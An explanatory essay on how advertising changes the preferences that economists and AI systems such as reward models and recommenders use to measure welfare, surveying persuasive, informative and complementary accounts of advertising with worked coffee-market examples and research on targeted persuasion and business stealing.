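# Advertising, persuasion and the preferences that welfare-maximising systems rely on

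## Why preferences are used to measure welfare, and how advertising disturbs them

In economics, a preference is a ranking of alternatives, so someone who chooses tea when coffee is also available prefers tea. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes. Economists commonly measure welfare by preferences, so a policy or purchase counts as an improvement when it gives people more of what they prefer. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted much of this practice. A welfare-maximising system is any system, human or automated, that chooses actions to raise a measure of this kind, such as a ministry choosing between two railway lines or software choosing a kettle for its user. Advertisers, however, spend money to change what people prefer. When they succeed, the measure changes, but welfare may not have changed.

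Preferences are used to measure welfare partly for practical reasons. A person usually knows more about her own life than an official or a software engineer does, including whether she cooks, how thin her walls are and how much she values a quiet morning. Others can also count her choices, whereas no instrument can measure her well-being. Economists are also wary of telling people what is good for them. In *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, the economist Ian Steedman finds this caution defensible on anti-paternalist grounds, though he thinks it has kept economists from examining advertising properly.

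Analysts usually measure welfare by willingness to pay. Suppose a shopper would pay up to $150 for an espresso machine that sells for $100. Her consumer surplus is the difference, $50, and an analyst can add up the surpluses of all buyers to estimate what the machine is worth to them beyond its price. If she then sees an advertisement and becomes willing to pay up to $200, her measured surplus doubles to $100, although the machine hasn't changed. The measured gain is the same whether or not the advertisement told her something true and useful.

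Philosophers disagree about how preference is tied to welfare. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends the view that welfare consists in getting what one prefers, at least when one is well informed. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject this view because people sometimes prefer things for reasons other than their own interest, and people with false beliefs sometimes prefer what is worse for them. They still use preferences as evidence of welfare, because what people prefer is a reliable sign of what is good for them when they are looking after their own interests and judge those interests reasonably well.

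In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch describes Hausman's version of the evidential account, which requires that a person has true beliefs about the options, can competently judge which of them will do her good, and is choosing with her own good in view. A smoker who knows the risks but keeps smoking from weakness of will fails the last condition, and so does a mildly hungry person who gives his sandwich to a famished stranger. Advertising can affect whether these conditions are met. An honest advertisement that gives a machine's noise level makes a shopper's choice better evidence of what is good for her, and a false one makes it worse evidence.

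Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that defenders of the account still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough. Hersch objects that life-satisfaction surveys or life expectancy can pass the same kind of test, so the account gives no special reason to rely on choices when the measures disagree. To tell whether people are judging well, an analyst also needs some idea of what is good for them, and Hausman relies here on commonplaces, such as that illness makes people worse off. But policy-makers need people's choices as a guide in cases that commonplaces do not settle, such as whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester. Most advertised products probably fall into this group. No commonplace settles which of two espresso machines will make a life go better, so an analyst who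 suspects that an advertisement misled a buyer has little to check the buyer's choice against.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Automated systems use both stated and revealed preferences. A stated preference is what a person says she wants, in a rating, a survey answer or a request, while a revealed preference is what her choices imply she wants.

Developers of language models, the software behind chatbots, rely heavily on stated preferences. One common method is to show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly on the reward model. They use preferences for much the same reason the economists did. Most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write down what makes a good answer to every possible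 question.

Recommenders, the programs that choose which songs, videos or products a user sees next, work mostly from revealed preferences such as clicks and listening history. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reported that platforms had widely dropped systems built on users' ratings because ratings predicted behaviour less well. But a system can accurately predict what users will do next even if they are not glad afterwards that they did it.

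A shopping assistant, a program that finds or buys products on request, receives both stated and revealed preferences. A request for "a quiet espresso machine under $200" is a stated preference, and the user then reveals preferences through what they open, buy and send back.

People do not always report their preferences honestly, and the wording of a question can shift their answers. Inferring preferences from choices has a deeper problem, which Franklin and colleagues take from a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018). Without some assumption about values, an observer cannot work out from behaviour alone both what a person wants and how rationally she is pursuing it. A shopper who buys the espresso machine after the fortieth advertisement may have come to want it, or she may have wanted all along to save the money and given in. The purchase record is the same either way. The computer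 scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that AI should aim to "maximise the realization of human preferences". For a system with that aim, the purchase is a success if she came to want the machine and a failure if she gave in.

### Galbraith's dependence effect

Economists had mostly left influences on people's wants out of their analysis. In *Consumer Behavior and the Dependence Effect*, an extract from his book *The Affluent Society*, the Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) objected that they took wants as "given data" and saw their task as finding the means to satisfy them.

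People defend the production of more goods by pointing to the wants that the goods satisfy. Galbraith argued that this defence is circular if making and selling the goods also creates the wants. He did not object to odd or frivolous wants as such. In his example, if demons assailed a man every morning and gave him a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots, there would be every reason to supply them. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and each attempt to satisfy them stirred them to greater effort, he might wonder whether to get rid of the demons instead of seeking more goods.

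Galbraith argued that production creates wants in two ways. One is emulation, in which households come to want what their neighbours have. The other is advertising and salesmanship, whose main function he took to be creating desires that did not exist before. He put American advertising expenditure at about $10 billion in 1956, and the fortieth-anniversary edition of his chapter *The Dependence Effect* (1958) gives about $110 billion for 1987. Such spending shows that firms thought advertising was profitable, but not that it created wants, since a firm can also profit by taking a rival's customers. Galbraith himself accepted that only part of the spending went on creating new desires.

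His conclusion is more guarded than his images. In a rich society, he wrote, we can no longer assume that welfare is greater at a higher level of production; it may be the same. A household might have eight of the ten things it wants and, some years later, sixteen of the twenty things it wants. It then owns twice as much but has met the same share of its wants. He used the term "dependence effect" for the way wants depend on the process that satisfies them.

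He added a weaker argument, that wants which advertisers can create cannot be very urgent, because a hungry man never has to be told that he needs food. This is true of hunger, but a person with high blood pressure and no symptoms may badly need someone to tell her that a treatment exists.

### Hayek's reply

Friedrich Hayek, an economist of the opposite political camp, answered in 1961 with a three-page article, "The Non Sequitur of the 'Dependence Effect'", which DiLorenzo (2025) reprints in *Hayek for the 21st Century*. Hayek accepted the premise but denied that anything followed from it. He thought that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate, and that people learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. Nobody wanted literature before it existed, and his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him. Schools deliberately instil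 such tastes in the young, and even employ producers of literature to do it. Hayek argued that if a want matters little because the supply of the good created it, then literature must matter little too.

This objection succeeds against the argument as Galbraith stated it. He required urgent wants to be "original with" the person who has them, and almost no wants in civilised life meet that requirement. Nor can he rely on the point that production creates the wants it satisfies, because literature does the same.

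Galbraith wrote that wants "depend on" production or are its "fruit", avoiding the word "determine". Hayek then argued that Galbraith's conclusion requires producers to *determine* what people want, which no producer can do. Each producer is one influence among many, its rivals try to steer consumers elsewhere, and the consumer still chooses among all their offers. Even a consumer under pressure from a single producer would be influenced by the example of other people, which Hayek thought much more powerful. But he conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

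The concession matters more now than it did in 1961. A want is not suspect just because it came from other people, but it might be if an interested party controlled it. A teacher and an advertiser may both try to give someone a taste she lacks, but the teacher's pay does not normally depend on how often she indulges it, while the advertiser will be content with any want that leads to a sale. The buyer may be perfectly happy with her new taste, but the advertiser's success is not evidence that the taste serves her.

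How much control anyone has over people's wants is a question of fact, and Hayek based his answer on the market he knew, where many sellers acted without coordination and none of them chose a person's neighbours. A recommender selects which offers a person sees and, on a social platform, which other people's examples reach her. Franklin and colleagues describe a loop in which recommendations change behaviour, behaviour changes preferences, and the changed preferences shape the next recommendations. This is far from proof that a platform can dictate wants in Hayek's strong sense. But Hayek was asking whether influence justified overriding people's spending decisions, so he reasonably required a high degree of control. Someone who only wants to know whether clicks still track welfare should worry about much smaller effects, particularly if they all favour whoever paid.

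### Beliefs, values and records

An advertiser can change what a person believes, what she values, or what a system records about her. Steedman separates beliefs from values with a model from the economist Kelvin Lancaster, in which people want goods for their characteristics. A shopper might judge an espresso machine by the taste of its coffee and by its noise, size and looks. If *b(x)* is the bundle of characteristics she believes product *x* to have, and *v* gives the value she puts on any such bundle, then she ranks products by *v(b(x))*. An advertiser who tells her that the machine is quiet changes *b*. One who persuades her that a serious host serves proper espresso changes *v*, but not her beliefs about the machine. Either change may lead her to buy it, and the sales figures will look the same.

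They may still call for different verdicts. Beliefs can usually be checked against facts, and satisfying a well-informed preference seems worth more than satisfying an ill-informed one. But Steedman argues that no description of a product can be complete, so a critic can only say that the seller left out something relevant, and someone must decide what is relevant. Steedman adds that some claims become true because enough people believe them. A seller who calls a product fashionable may be wrong at first and right later.

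There is no such fact for values, or none that people agree on. Steedman reports an argument by the philosopher Roger Crisp (1987) that persuasive advertising can still be wrong because it overrides the consumer's autonomy. Steedman is less sure that consumers are so easily fooled, though he grants that some people, adults as well as children, are more easily swayed than others.

Standard welfare economics is of little help with either kind of change. Under the Pareto test, its basic test, a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off, by each person's own preferences. The test needs one ranking per person, but persuasion leaves two, her pre-influence and post-influence preferences. Sometimes the two agree. Steedman works through a simple exchange of two goods in which the sellers use up some of their stock on promotion, the price moves in their favour, and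 the buyers end up with less of both goods, which is a loss by either ranking. When the rankings conflict, the Pareto test gives no answer. Some philosophers would use neither ranking, and would instead use what the person would want if she were fully informed and had reflected.

The record can change while beliefs and values stay the same. No system has direct access to *v(b(x))*, only to the clicks, ratings and orders stored under *x*. A seller who pays for the top place on a results page collects clicks from people who click on whatever comes first, and a seller who buys false reviews adds stated preferences that no customer held. In these cases the shopper may want exactly what she always wanted, but the system serves her something else. Better data would fix that problem, but if an advertiser has changed the shopper's values, better data would only describe the changed values more accurately.

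Persuasion therefore changes preferences, which change the record, then the objective and the outcome, though some sellers influence the record directly. Suppose an advertisement convinces the shopper that she needs a coffee machine with a milk frother, and she clicks on three of them. The recommender is built to maximise predicted clicks, and its prediction for frothers goes up, so the next day it shows more of them to her and to other customers with similar histories. She buys one. The data will not include whether she drinks better coffee or puts the machine in a cupboard after a month, unless she returns it or somebody asks her.

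## Three accounts of what an advertisement changes

In the textbook model of a competitive market, buyers have fixed tastes and already know the price and quality of everything on sale. Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, a survey of a century of research, points out that such buyers would have no reason to respond to advertising. Real buyers do respond, so economists have had to give up part of the model, but they disagree about which part. Some think advertising is persuasive and changes people's tastes. Others think it is informative and tells people things they did not know. A third group thinks it is complementary, meaning that people's tastes stay the same but they get more out of a product when its seller advertises it. Bagwell finds each account plausible at some level, but concludes from the evidence that none holds in every market.

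Theory alone does not settle whether advertising raises prices. Edward Chamberlin, who brought advertising into economic theory in 1933, described three effects. Advertising costs money, which the price has to cover. It also increases sales, which may let the firm produce more cheaply. And it can make buyers more sensitive to price, by telling them about prices, or less sensitive, by attaching them to a brand. The persuasive and informative accounts differ most over this third effect.

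### Advertising as persuasion

Most economists who wrote about advertising in the first half of the twentieth century saw it as persuasion. Braithwaite (1928) treated the preferences a buyer had before seeing an advertisement as her true ones. On this view, an advertisement that raises demand leads people to buy the wrong amounts, at prices that also have to cover the advertising. Braithwaite allowed that larger sales might lower production costs. But she showed that, judged by those original preferences, a monopolist's advertising can raise consumer surplus only if the price falls, and a small fall may not be enough.

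Nicholas Kaldor (1950) argued that because sellers give advertising away and recover its cost through the product's price, nobody learns what buyers would have paid for it separately, and there is no reason to expect the market to supply the right amount. He accepted that advertisements carry some information, but it comes from an interested party, and he thought advertising was a wasteful way to provide it.

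On this account, buyers who are attached to a brand shop around less, so its seller can charge them more. New firms also find it harder to enter the market. Braithwaite expected them to need even more advertising than the established firm did, because they must build a reputation against an existing one. Advertisers replied that a reputation guarantees quality, since no firm would spend money putting its name to a poor product. She thought this guarantee was weak, because some firms had made quick profits from inferior goods with a manufactured reputation, buyers can be poor judges of quality and stay with a bad product, and a reliable shopkeeper already vouches for what he sells. If she was right, a repeat purchase is evidence of attachment but only weak evidence of satisfaction. However, Bagwell finds no strong evidence that advertising consistently makes buyers more loyal.

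### Advertising as information

George Stigler (1961) started from the fact that shops charge different prices for the same good. They can do so because buyers need time and effort to find out who sells what, and for how much. Advertising reduces that effort. Once buyers can compare prices easily, a firm that cuts its price wins more customers, so this account predicts lower prices where firms advertise. Advertising also makes it easier for a new firm to enter the market, because the firm can let buyers know it exists.

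But many advertisements contain hardly any facts. Phillip Nelson, in papers of 1970 and 1974, argued that even these can be informative. He distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can judge before buying, from experience goods, whose quality she learns only by using them. A dress is roughly a search good, and a tin of soup is an experience good. A soup maker cannot prove in an advertisement that its soup tastes good, but a buyer can learn something from the company's choice to advertise at all.

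Nelson gave three reasons for this. Efficient firms gain most from extra sales, so the firms that advertise heavily tend to be those that offer good deals. Firms also aim their advertising at the people most likely to value the product, which helps match products with buyers. Finally, advertising reminds people of a brand they have tried, which benefits a firm most when its customers liked the brand. On this account, repeat buyers come back because they liked the product, and heavy advertising is a sign that the product has many such buyers.

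Buyers do not have to reason any of this out. If they simply respond to advertising, the firms with the best products profit most from it and so advertise the most, which makes the buyers' response sensible. The economist Richard Schmalensee (1978) objected that if low-quality goods are cheaper to make, their sellers may earn more on each extra sale, and the worst products might then be advertised the most.

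### Advertising as part of the product

Stigler and Gary Becker (1977) argued that people ultimately want things they cannot buy directly, such as social prestige, which they produce for themselves by combining goods with advertising. In the simplest version, someone who buys *X* units of a good that the seller advertises at level *A* obtains *g(A)X* units of prestige, where *g* rises with *A*. More advertising makes each unit yield more prestige, so demand rises without any change in tastes. Stigler and Becker wrote that advertising makes the household believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that it gets more from the product. Whether the belief is correct matters greatly for judging welfare, though not for predicting sales.

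Becker and Kevin Murphy (1993) put advertising into the buyer's utility function, *U(A, X, Y)*, where *A* is advertising, *X* is the advertised good and *Y* is everything else she consumes. They assumed only that more advertising makes an additional unit of *X* worth more to her. The advertising may be pleasant or unpleasant. If a television viewer dislikes commercials, the advertiser in effect compensates her for watching them with a free programme. Because *U* never changes, economists can apply their usual welfare methods even to advertising that contains no information. Becker and Murphy found that a monopolist supplies too little advertising if people like it and more of it would not raise the price, because the seller cannot capture the full value of the advertising to them.

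This account is hard to test. Its specific predictions depend on assumptions about *U* or *g*, which nobody can observe, so it is consistent with prices rising, falling or staying the same. It is also consistent with different patterns of repeat buying, although people who value the prestige would presumably keep buying as long as the advertising maintained it. Bagwell also notes that people cannot refuse every advertisement they dislike. Someone who dislikes a poster on a passing bus has already seen it, and gets no free programme in return.

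### One advertisement under each account

Suppose a single firm sells a brand of ground coffee. The most eager buyer would pay $10 for a bag, and willingness to pay falls by $1 with every thousand bags sold, so it is 10 − *q* dollars after *q* thousand bags. Each bag costs $2 to make. The firm's profit, in thousands of dollars, is (10 − *q* − 2)*q*, which is highest at *q* = 4, so it sells 4,000 bags at $6 each. Those bags are worth $32,000 to their buyers and cost $8,000 to make, which leaves a total surplus of $24,000. The firm gets $16,000 as profit and the buyers get $8,000 as consumer surplus.

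The firm now runs an advertisement that costs $5,000 and raises everyone's willingness to pay by $2, to 12 − *q*. The firm's best choice is to sell 5,000 bags at $7, and its profit after paying for the advertisement rises to $20,000.

If the advertisement was pure persuasion, and pre-influence preferences are the buyers' true ones, the buyers are worse off. The 4,000 existing sales cost them $1 more each, and the additional 1,000 bags go to people who pay $7 for coffee that was worth between $5 and $6 to them. Consumer surplus falls from $8,000 to $2,500, and total surplus from $24,000 to $22,500. The price would have had to fall to about $5.53 to keep consumer surplus at $8,000, which illustrates Braithwaite's point.

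Suppose instead that the advertisement made the brand prestigious, so buyers enjoy serving it to guests. The existing buyers then pay $1 more for coffee that gives them $2 worth of extra enjoyment. Consumer surplus rises to $12,500 and total surplus to $32,500.

Or perhaps the advertisement truthfully reported that the coffee is unusually low in a contaminant that nobody can taste. In that case the coffee was always worth 12 − *q*, and buyers had undervalued it. Before the advertisement, the 4,000 bags really produced a total surplus of $32,000, of which buyers got $16,000 without knowing it. Afterwards total surplus is $32,500, because another 1,000 people buy coffee that is good for them. But the true information leaves buyers as a group worse off. Consumer surplus falls to $12,500, because the firm now charges existing buyers for a benefit that they used to get free.

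| What the advertisement did | Total surplus, before and after | Consumer surplus, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded, judged by pre-influence preferences | $24,000 → $22,500 | $8,000 → $2,500 |
| Added prestige to the product | $24,000 → $32,500 | $8,000 → $12,500 |
| Revealed a value that was always there | $32,000 → $32,500 | $16,000 → $12,500 |

The sales records are the same in all three cases, 4,000 bags at $6 and then 5,000 at $7, so a welfare-maximising system that learns from sales cannot distinguish them. The price increase does not distinguish them either, since the price rises by a dollar even when the advertisement is true and useful. If an analyst programs the system to calculate consumer surplus from willingness to pay before and after the advertisement, the result rises from $8,000 to $12,500. That is correct only if the advertisement added something to the product,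 so using this method means assuming the complementary account. Finding out which account is true requires other evidence, such as what buyers believed about the coffee beforehand and whether the advertisement's claim was correct.

### Dixit and Norman's result

In *Advertising and Welfare*, Dixit and Norman (1978) looked for a conclusion about taste-changing advertising that would hold whether welfare was judged by consumers' old tastes or their new ones. They required that the same tastes be used to judge outcomes before and after the advertising. They found that a monopolist whose advertising raises its price advertises too much, even when welfare is judged by the new tastes and includes the monopolist's profits.

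Let *x* be the number of units sold, *p* the price, *c* the cost of making a unit and *K* the advertising bill. Profit is (*p* − *c*)*x* − *K*. A small increase in advertising changes sales by *dx*, the price by *dp* and the bill by *dK*, so profit changes by

dΠ = (p − c)dx + x·dp − dK.

Welfare is what the units are worth to their buyers, minus the cost of making and advertising them. The additional *dx* units go to people who are only just willing to pay the price, so each is worth about *p*. The units that people were already buying are worth what they were before, because the standard is fixed. Welfare therefore changes by

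dW = (p − c)dx − dK = dΠ − x·dp.

A firm that has chosen its advertising and price to maximise profit has nothing to gain from a small change, so dΠ = 0 and

dW = −x·dp.

If more advertising would raise the price, it would lower welfare, and slightly less advertising would raise welfare. The firm counts the term *x·dp*, the extra money it collects on sales it was already making, as a gain, but this money is only a transfer from buyers. Any small increase in price-raising advertising that benefits society is therefore also profitable, but a profitable increase may not benefit society. This holds whether welfare is measured by tastes just before or just after the increase, because the two differ only slightly and few additional units are sold.

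To see the size of the effect, suppose the coffee firm must spend 1.25*s*² thousand dollars to raise willingness to pay by *s* dollars, so a $2 rise costs $5,000 as before. The $2 rise is then the most profitable one. If the firm advertised enough to raise willingness to pay by another 10 cents, it would raise its price by 5 cents. That adds $250 to the price of 5,000 bags, and welfare falls by about the same amount. By the preferences people had before any advertising, the loss is about $350, because the additional buyers also pay for coffee that was never worth the price to them.

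The firm spends $5,000 on advertising. The best amount would have been about $1,500 judged by post-influence preferences, held fixed at 12 − *q*, and about $660 judged by pre-influence preferences. The best amount is above zero even by pre-influence preferences because a monopolist sells too little, and a little advertising partly corrects this by raising sales. However, the gain goes to the firm, and buyers are still worse off by their pre-influence preferences.

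### Objections to the result

Franklin Fisher and John McGowan (1979) objected that this calculation leaves out a benefit to existing customers. If the advertisement makes the coffee more enjoyable, it does so for them too. In the example they gain $2 on each of 4,000 bags, or $8,000, which is the gap between the $24,000 and $32,000 starting points in the table. Counting this benefit reverses the result, because another 10 cents of willingness to pay would give buyers of the 5,000 bags already sold $500 more enjoyment. After the $250 loss, welfare would rise by $250. The firm would be advertising too little, and the best amount would be nearly $14,700.

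Dixit and Norman acknowledged that their method ignores the benefit to existing customers, but they can defend this by their insistence on a single standard. To count the $8,000, an analyst has to measure the coffee by the old tastes before the advertisement and by the new tastes afterwards. If tastes really changed, the $8,000 comes entirely from that switch, because the buyers have the same 4,000 bags as before. If tastes stayed the same and the advertisement added prestige, the standard never changed and the $8,000 is a real gain. Both sides' algebra is correct, but they disagree about whether advertising changes what people value or gives them more of something they already valued.

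The informative account leads to a different objection. Suppose a second group of shoppers, equal in size to the first and with the same tastes, learns from the advertisement that the coffee exists. The firm keeps its price at $6 and sells 8,000 bags. Consumer surplus doubles to $16,000, and total surplus rises from $24,000 to $43,000 after the advertising bill. Nobody's tastes have changed, so there is no choice of standard to make. Because *dp* is zero, the harm that Dixit and Norman identified disappears. The firm will advertise too little because it earns $4 on each new bag but not the roughly $2 that the average new buyer gains.

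Bagwell sets out a general version of this case, in which each advertisement reaches one person at random. If a monopolist sends *A* advertisements to a population of *N*, it reaches a share of about 1 − *e*^(−*A/N*). Returns diminish because more of the advertisements reach people who have already seen one. If the unit cost is constant, advertising doesn't change the price, and the monopolist advertises too little.

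This argument does not justify every informative advertisement. Existing buyers learned from the report about the contaminant that their coffee was better than they had thought, but they had already been getting that benefit. The welfare calculation is then the same as Dixit and Norman's with post-influence preferences, and by their argument the firm overspends on informing people. Informative advertising raises welfare most when it reaches people who would otherwise have bought nothing.

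Shapiro's (1980) comment on Dixit and Norman's article, also titled *Advertising and Welfare*, identifies a problem with their method that can arise when there is more than one buyer. Suppose Ann would pay $8 for a bag and Bob $5, and the price is $6, so only Ann buys. An advertisement then raises Bob's valuation to $11 but doesn't change Ann's. Dixit and Norman's method values the first bag at $11, the top of the new demand curve, because Bob now values it most. But Ann was the one who had the bag before the advertisement, and she values it at $8. The method therefore overstates welfare before the advertisement by $3 and understates the gain. The coffee example avoids this problem because the advertisement raises everyone's valuation equally, so the keenest buyers stay the same people, but an advertisement that works much better on some people than on others would not avoid it.

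The result also depends on advertising raising the price, and Bagwell considers the evidence for that mixed. With several firms, however, advertising can be excessive even when it lowers the price, because each firm gains partly by taking sales from its rivals.

### Targeted persuasion

The older models suit newspapers and television, where a firm could do little more than choose how much to advertise to everybody. In *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, Dai and Koh (2024, revised September 2025) ask what happens when an advertiser can choose whom to persuade and by how much. They have in mind social media advertising, tailored search results, recommender systems and conversations with language models. Their main model covers only persuasion that directly raises what people are willing to pay, and an extension adds information.

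In Dai and Koh's model, a designer knows what each person would pay for a product and can raise anyone's valuation from *x* to *y*, at a cost that grows steeply with the size of the increase. The designer could be the seller, a platform or someone who wants to help buyers. A monopolist then sees the new demand and sets one price *p* for everybody. Dai and Koh measure a buyer's welfare in two ways. The ex-ante measure uses her valuation before the influence, so she gains *x* − *p*, which is negative if persuasion made her pay more than the product was originally worth to her. The ex-post measure uses her valuation after the influence, so she gains *y* − *p*. They connect the ex-ante measure with the view that advertising manipulates people, and the ex-post measure with Becker and Murphy's view that it adds to the product.

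By the ex-ante measure, the best plan has the same form whoever the designer wants to benefit. The designer picks a target price and a lower cut-off, raises every valuation between them exactly to the price, and leaves the rest unchanged. People just below the price come first because they are the cheapest to persuade. Persuading someone who still won't buy wastes money, and so does raising a valuation above the price, which adds nothing to welfare and tempts the seller to charge more.

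Their main example has valuations spread evenly, here from $0 to $100, and a product that costs nothing to make. Raising someone's valuation by $10 costs $2, and raising it by $20 costs $8. Without advertising, the monopolist charges $50 and half the people buy, which gives a consumer surplus of $12.50 per person in the population. If its advertising must raise everyone's valuation equally, the monopolist raises them by about $14 and charges $57, and ex-ante consumer surplus falls to about $8.

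With targeting, the formulas give a monopoly price of about $82, at which only 18 people in 100 would buy unprompted. The monopolist persuades another 64, whose valuations run from about $18 up to the price, and stops when persuading one more person would cost as much as that person would pay. A higher price normally drives customers away, which limits what the monopolist can charge, but targeted persuasion lets it win back exactly the customers it would lose. Its profit roughly doubles, even after the cost of persuasion. By the ex-ante measure, buyers end up with a net loss of about $19 per person in the population, because most paid more than the product was worth to them and the rest paid a higher price than before.

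A designer who wants to help buyers can use the same tool to bring the price down to about $27. The monopolist can ignore the advertising, charge $50 and earn $25 per person in the population. To make it choose $27, the designer has to ensure that about 93 people in 100 will buy at that price. Only 73 would do so unprompted, so the designer persuades 20 more. Even though this plan is the best possible for buyers as a group, it depends on getting those 20 to buy against their own interests. They lose a little by their pre-influence preferences, while the other 73 gain a lot from the lower price, and ex-ante consumer surplus is roughly double what it would be without advertising.

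By the ex-post measure, the designer also has a reason to advertise to people who would buy anyway, because raising their valuations now counts as making them better off. But if too many people come to value the product highly, the monopolist will raise its price. The best plan therefore raises the valuations of a middle group exactly to the price, and if it leaves anyone out, it leaves out the people with the lowest valuations. It raises the keenest buyers' valuations until a further increase would cost more than it adds or lead the monopolist to charge more. In the example, the price is $25 and everyone buys.

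Whether targeting helps or harms buyers thus depends on who controls it. Dai and Koh prove that if higher valuations are rarer than lower ones, a profit-maximising seller charges more with targeted advertising than with uniform advertising, and leaves buyers worse off by the ex-post measure. Buyers are also worse off by the ex-ante measure if the seller reaches at least as many of them as it would with uniform advertising. A ban on targeting would limit this harm, but it could not make buyers better off than they would be with no advertising, because raising everyone's valuation equally never lowers the price. A regulator could do better by allowing targeting only within a chosen band of valuations and capping how far the seller may raise them. In principle, this gives buyers the largest possible gain and leaves the seller no better off than if it had not advertised. However, the regulator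 would need to know what people were willing to pay before anyone persuaded them.

Dai and Koh also let the designer decide how much buyers learn about whether the product suits them. A profit-maximising seller would tell them nothing and rely entirely on persuasion. A designer maximising ex-ante consumer surplus would give buyers partial information and use no persuasion, because information alone can lower the price without leading anyone to buy against her interests. This result assumes that the designer can supply information freely and in any form. If the designer cannot, some persuasion might still help buyers.

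The model assumes one seller, one price for everybody and a designer who knows every valuation exactly. Dai and Koh present it as the limit that advertising approaches as it becomes more precise. They do not say which measure of welfare is right. A designer who is unsure could give each measure a probability and maximise the average, or could choose the plan whose worst result across the measures is highest. The second method always selects the plan that maximises ex-ante welfare, because persuasion in this model only raises valuations, so the ex-ante measure never gives the higher figure. An outside analyst has less information than the designer, since she sees only what people do after persuasion. Dai and Koh are working on a way to calculate the lowest ex-ante welfare consistent with observed demand, prices and advertising spending, but it also requires a limit on how strongly valuations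 respond to persuasion, which sales records alone do not provide.

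## Whether advertising mainly moves buyers between rivals

Dai and Koh's model has a single seller, but most advertisers have competitors. If two coffee roasters advertise equally hard and end up with the customers they started with, neither has gained anything from the spending. Critics call this kind of advertising zero-sum and object to the waste. However, persuasion that only moves people between similar brands might do little harm to them, or to a system that learns from their choices.

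"Zero-sum" can mean several things, though. Market shares always add up to 100%, so any advertising is zero-sum in market share, even if it doubles the size of the market. A more informative claim is that advertising is zero-sum in sales, meaning that every extra bag one roaster sells is a bag its rivals fail to sell. There is then business stealing but no market expansion. If prices stay the same, such advertising is negative-sum in profit, because the firms together sell no more than before but have to pay for the advertising.

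The claim about sales does not imply that advertising leaves recorded preferences, such as clicks, orders and ratings, as they would have been if nobody had advertised. If the roaster with the worse coffee has the larger budget, its gains may equal its rival's losses, but a larger share of the recorded orders will now be for the worse coffee.

Around the start of the twentieth century, the economist Alfred Marshall distinguished constructive from combative advertising. As Bagwell describes it, constructive advertising tells people what is on sale and where, while combative advertising uses repetition to take buyers from a rival. Marshall thought the combative kind could be socially wasteful.

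### Why firms advertise when they would all prefer to stop

Suppose two roasters sell a total of 10,000 bags a month, whether or not they advertise, and earn $4 on each bag. Without advertising, each sells 5,000 bags. A campaign costs $6,000. If only one firm runs a campaign, it takes 2,500 sales from the other. If both do, the campaigns offset each other and each firm still sells 5,000 bags. Their monthly profits are as follows.

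| | Firm B does not advertise | Firm B advertises |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A does not advertise** | A earns $20,000, B earns $20,000 | A earns $10,000, B earns $24,000 |
| **Firm A advertises** | A earns $24,000, B earns $10,000 | A earns $14,000, B earns $14,000 |

Each firm earns $4,000 more by advertising, whatever the other does. So both advertise and earn $14,000 each, although each would earn $20,000 if a law banned both from advertising. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The firms sell 10,000 bags in every cell of the table, but their combined profit falls from $40,000 with no advertising to $28,000 when both advertise.

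Society does not necessarily lose the whole $12,000, since some of it may pay for the television programmes or websites that carry the advertisements. The coffee drinkers may not lose much either if the two brands are nearly the same.

Market expansion can reverse the problem. Suppose a campaign leads people to buy 2,000 more bags a month without taking sales from the other firm, and the new buyers choose evenly between the brands because they don't remember whose advertisement they saw. A firm that advertised alone would spend $6,000 to earn an extra $4,000, so neither firm advertises. If both did, each would sell 7,000 bags and earn $22,000, which is $2,000 more than without any advertising. The firms would therefore benefit from a joint campaign. American producers of orange juice, milk and beef pay for advertising jointly.

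### Separating business stealing from market expansion

Much of the older evidence suggests that advertising mainly moves buyers between rivals. Bagwell describes a study by Jean-Jacques Lambin (1976) of 107 brands in eight Western European countries, mainly in the 1960s. Advertising raised a brand's own sales and lowered its rivals' sales, and firms tended to respond to a rival's campaign by advertising more. Lambin found only limited evidence that advertising increased an industry's total sales. Other researchers found that it did for British cigarettes and for American oranges and cars, but not for British instant coffee. Their results conflict for American cigarettes.

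These studies are hard to interpret because firms choose where and when to advertise. Sinkinson and Starc (2017) give an example from cholesterol drugs in *Ask Your Doctor?*. If Lipitor becomes more popular in a city for reasons unrelated to advertising, its maker may advertise more there, and the maker of Crestor, a competing brand, may respond by advertising more too. Crestor's advertising will then coincide with high sales of Lipitor, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that Crestor's advertising increased them. To avoid this mistake, researchers look for differences in advertising that are unrelated to local demand.

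Bradley Shapiro (2018), in *Positive Spillovers and Free Riding in Advertising of Prescription Pharmaceuticals*, found such differences at the borders between American television markets. Each county belongs to one market and receives its local channels, so similar households a few miles apart can see different commercials. Five counties in the Cleveland market, for instance, border five in the Columbus market. If the maker of the antidepressant Zoloft advertised more in Columbus but not in Cleveland, Shapiro could see whether Zoloft prescriptions rose on the Columbus side compared with the Cleveland side. A cold month might increase both depression and advertising, but it would affect both sides about equally.

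Shapiro made this comparison at 153 borders, using the monthly prescriptions of a 5% sample of doctors who prescribed antidepressants between 1997 and 2003. As a check, he tested advertisements for over-the-counter sleep aids, which should not affect antidepressant prescriptions, and found no economically significant effect.

He found that a drug's advertising raised its rivals' sales as well as its own. By his estimate, if Zoloft's maker spent another dollar per 100 people in a month, doctors would immediately write about 70,000 more antidepressant prescriptions, only about 20,000 of them for Zoloft. A dollar is a large increase, because all the brands together spent an average of about $4 per 100 people each month.

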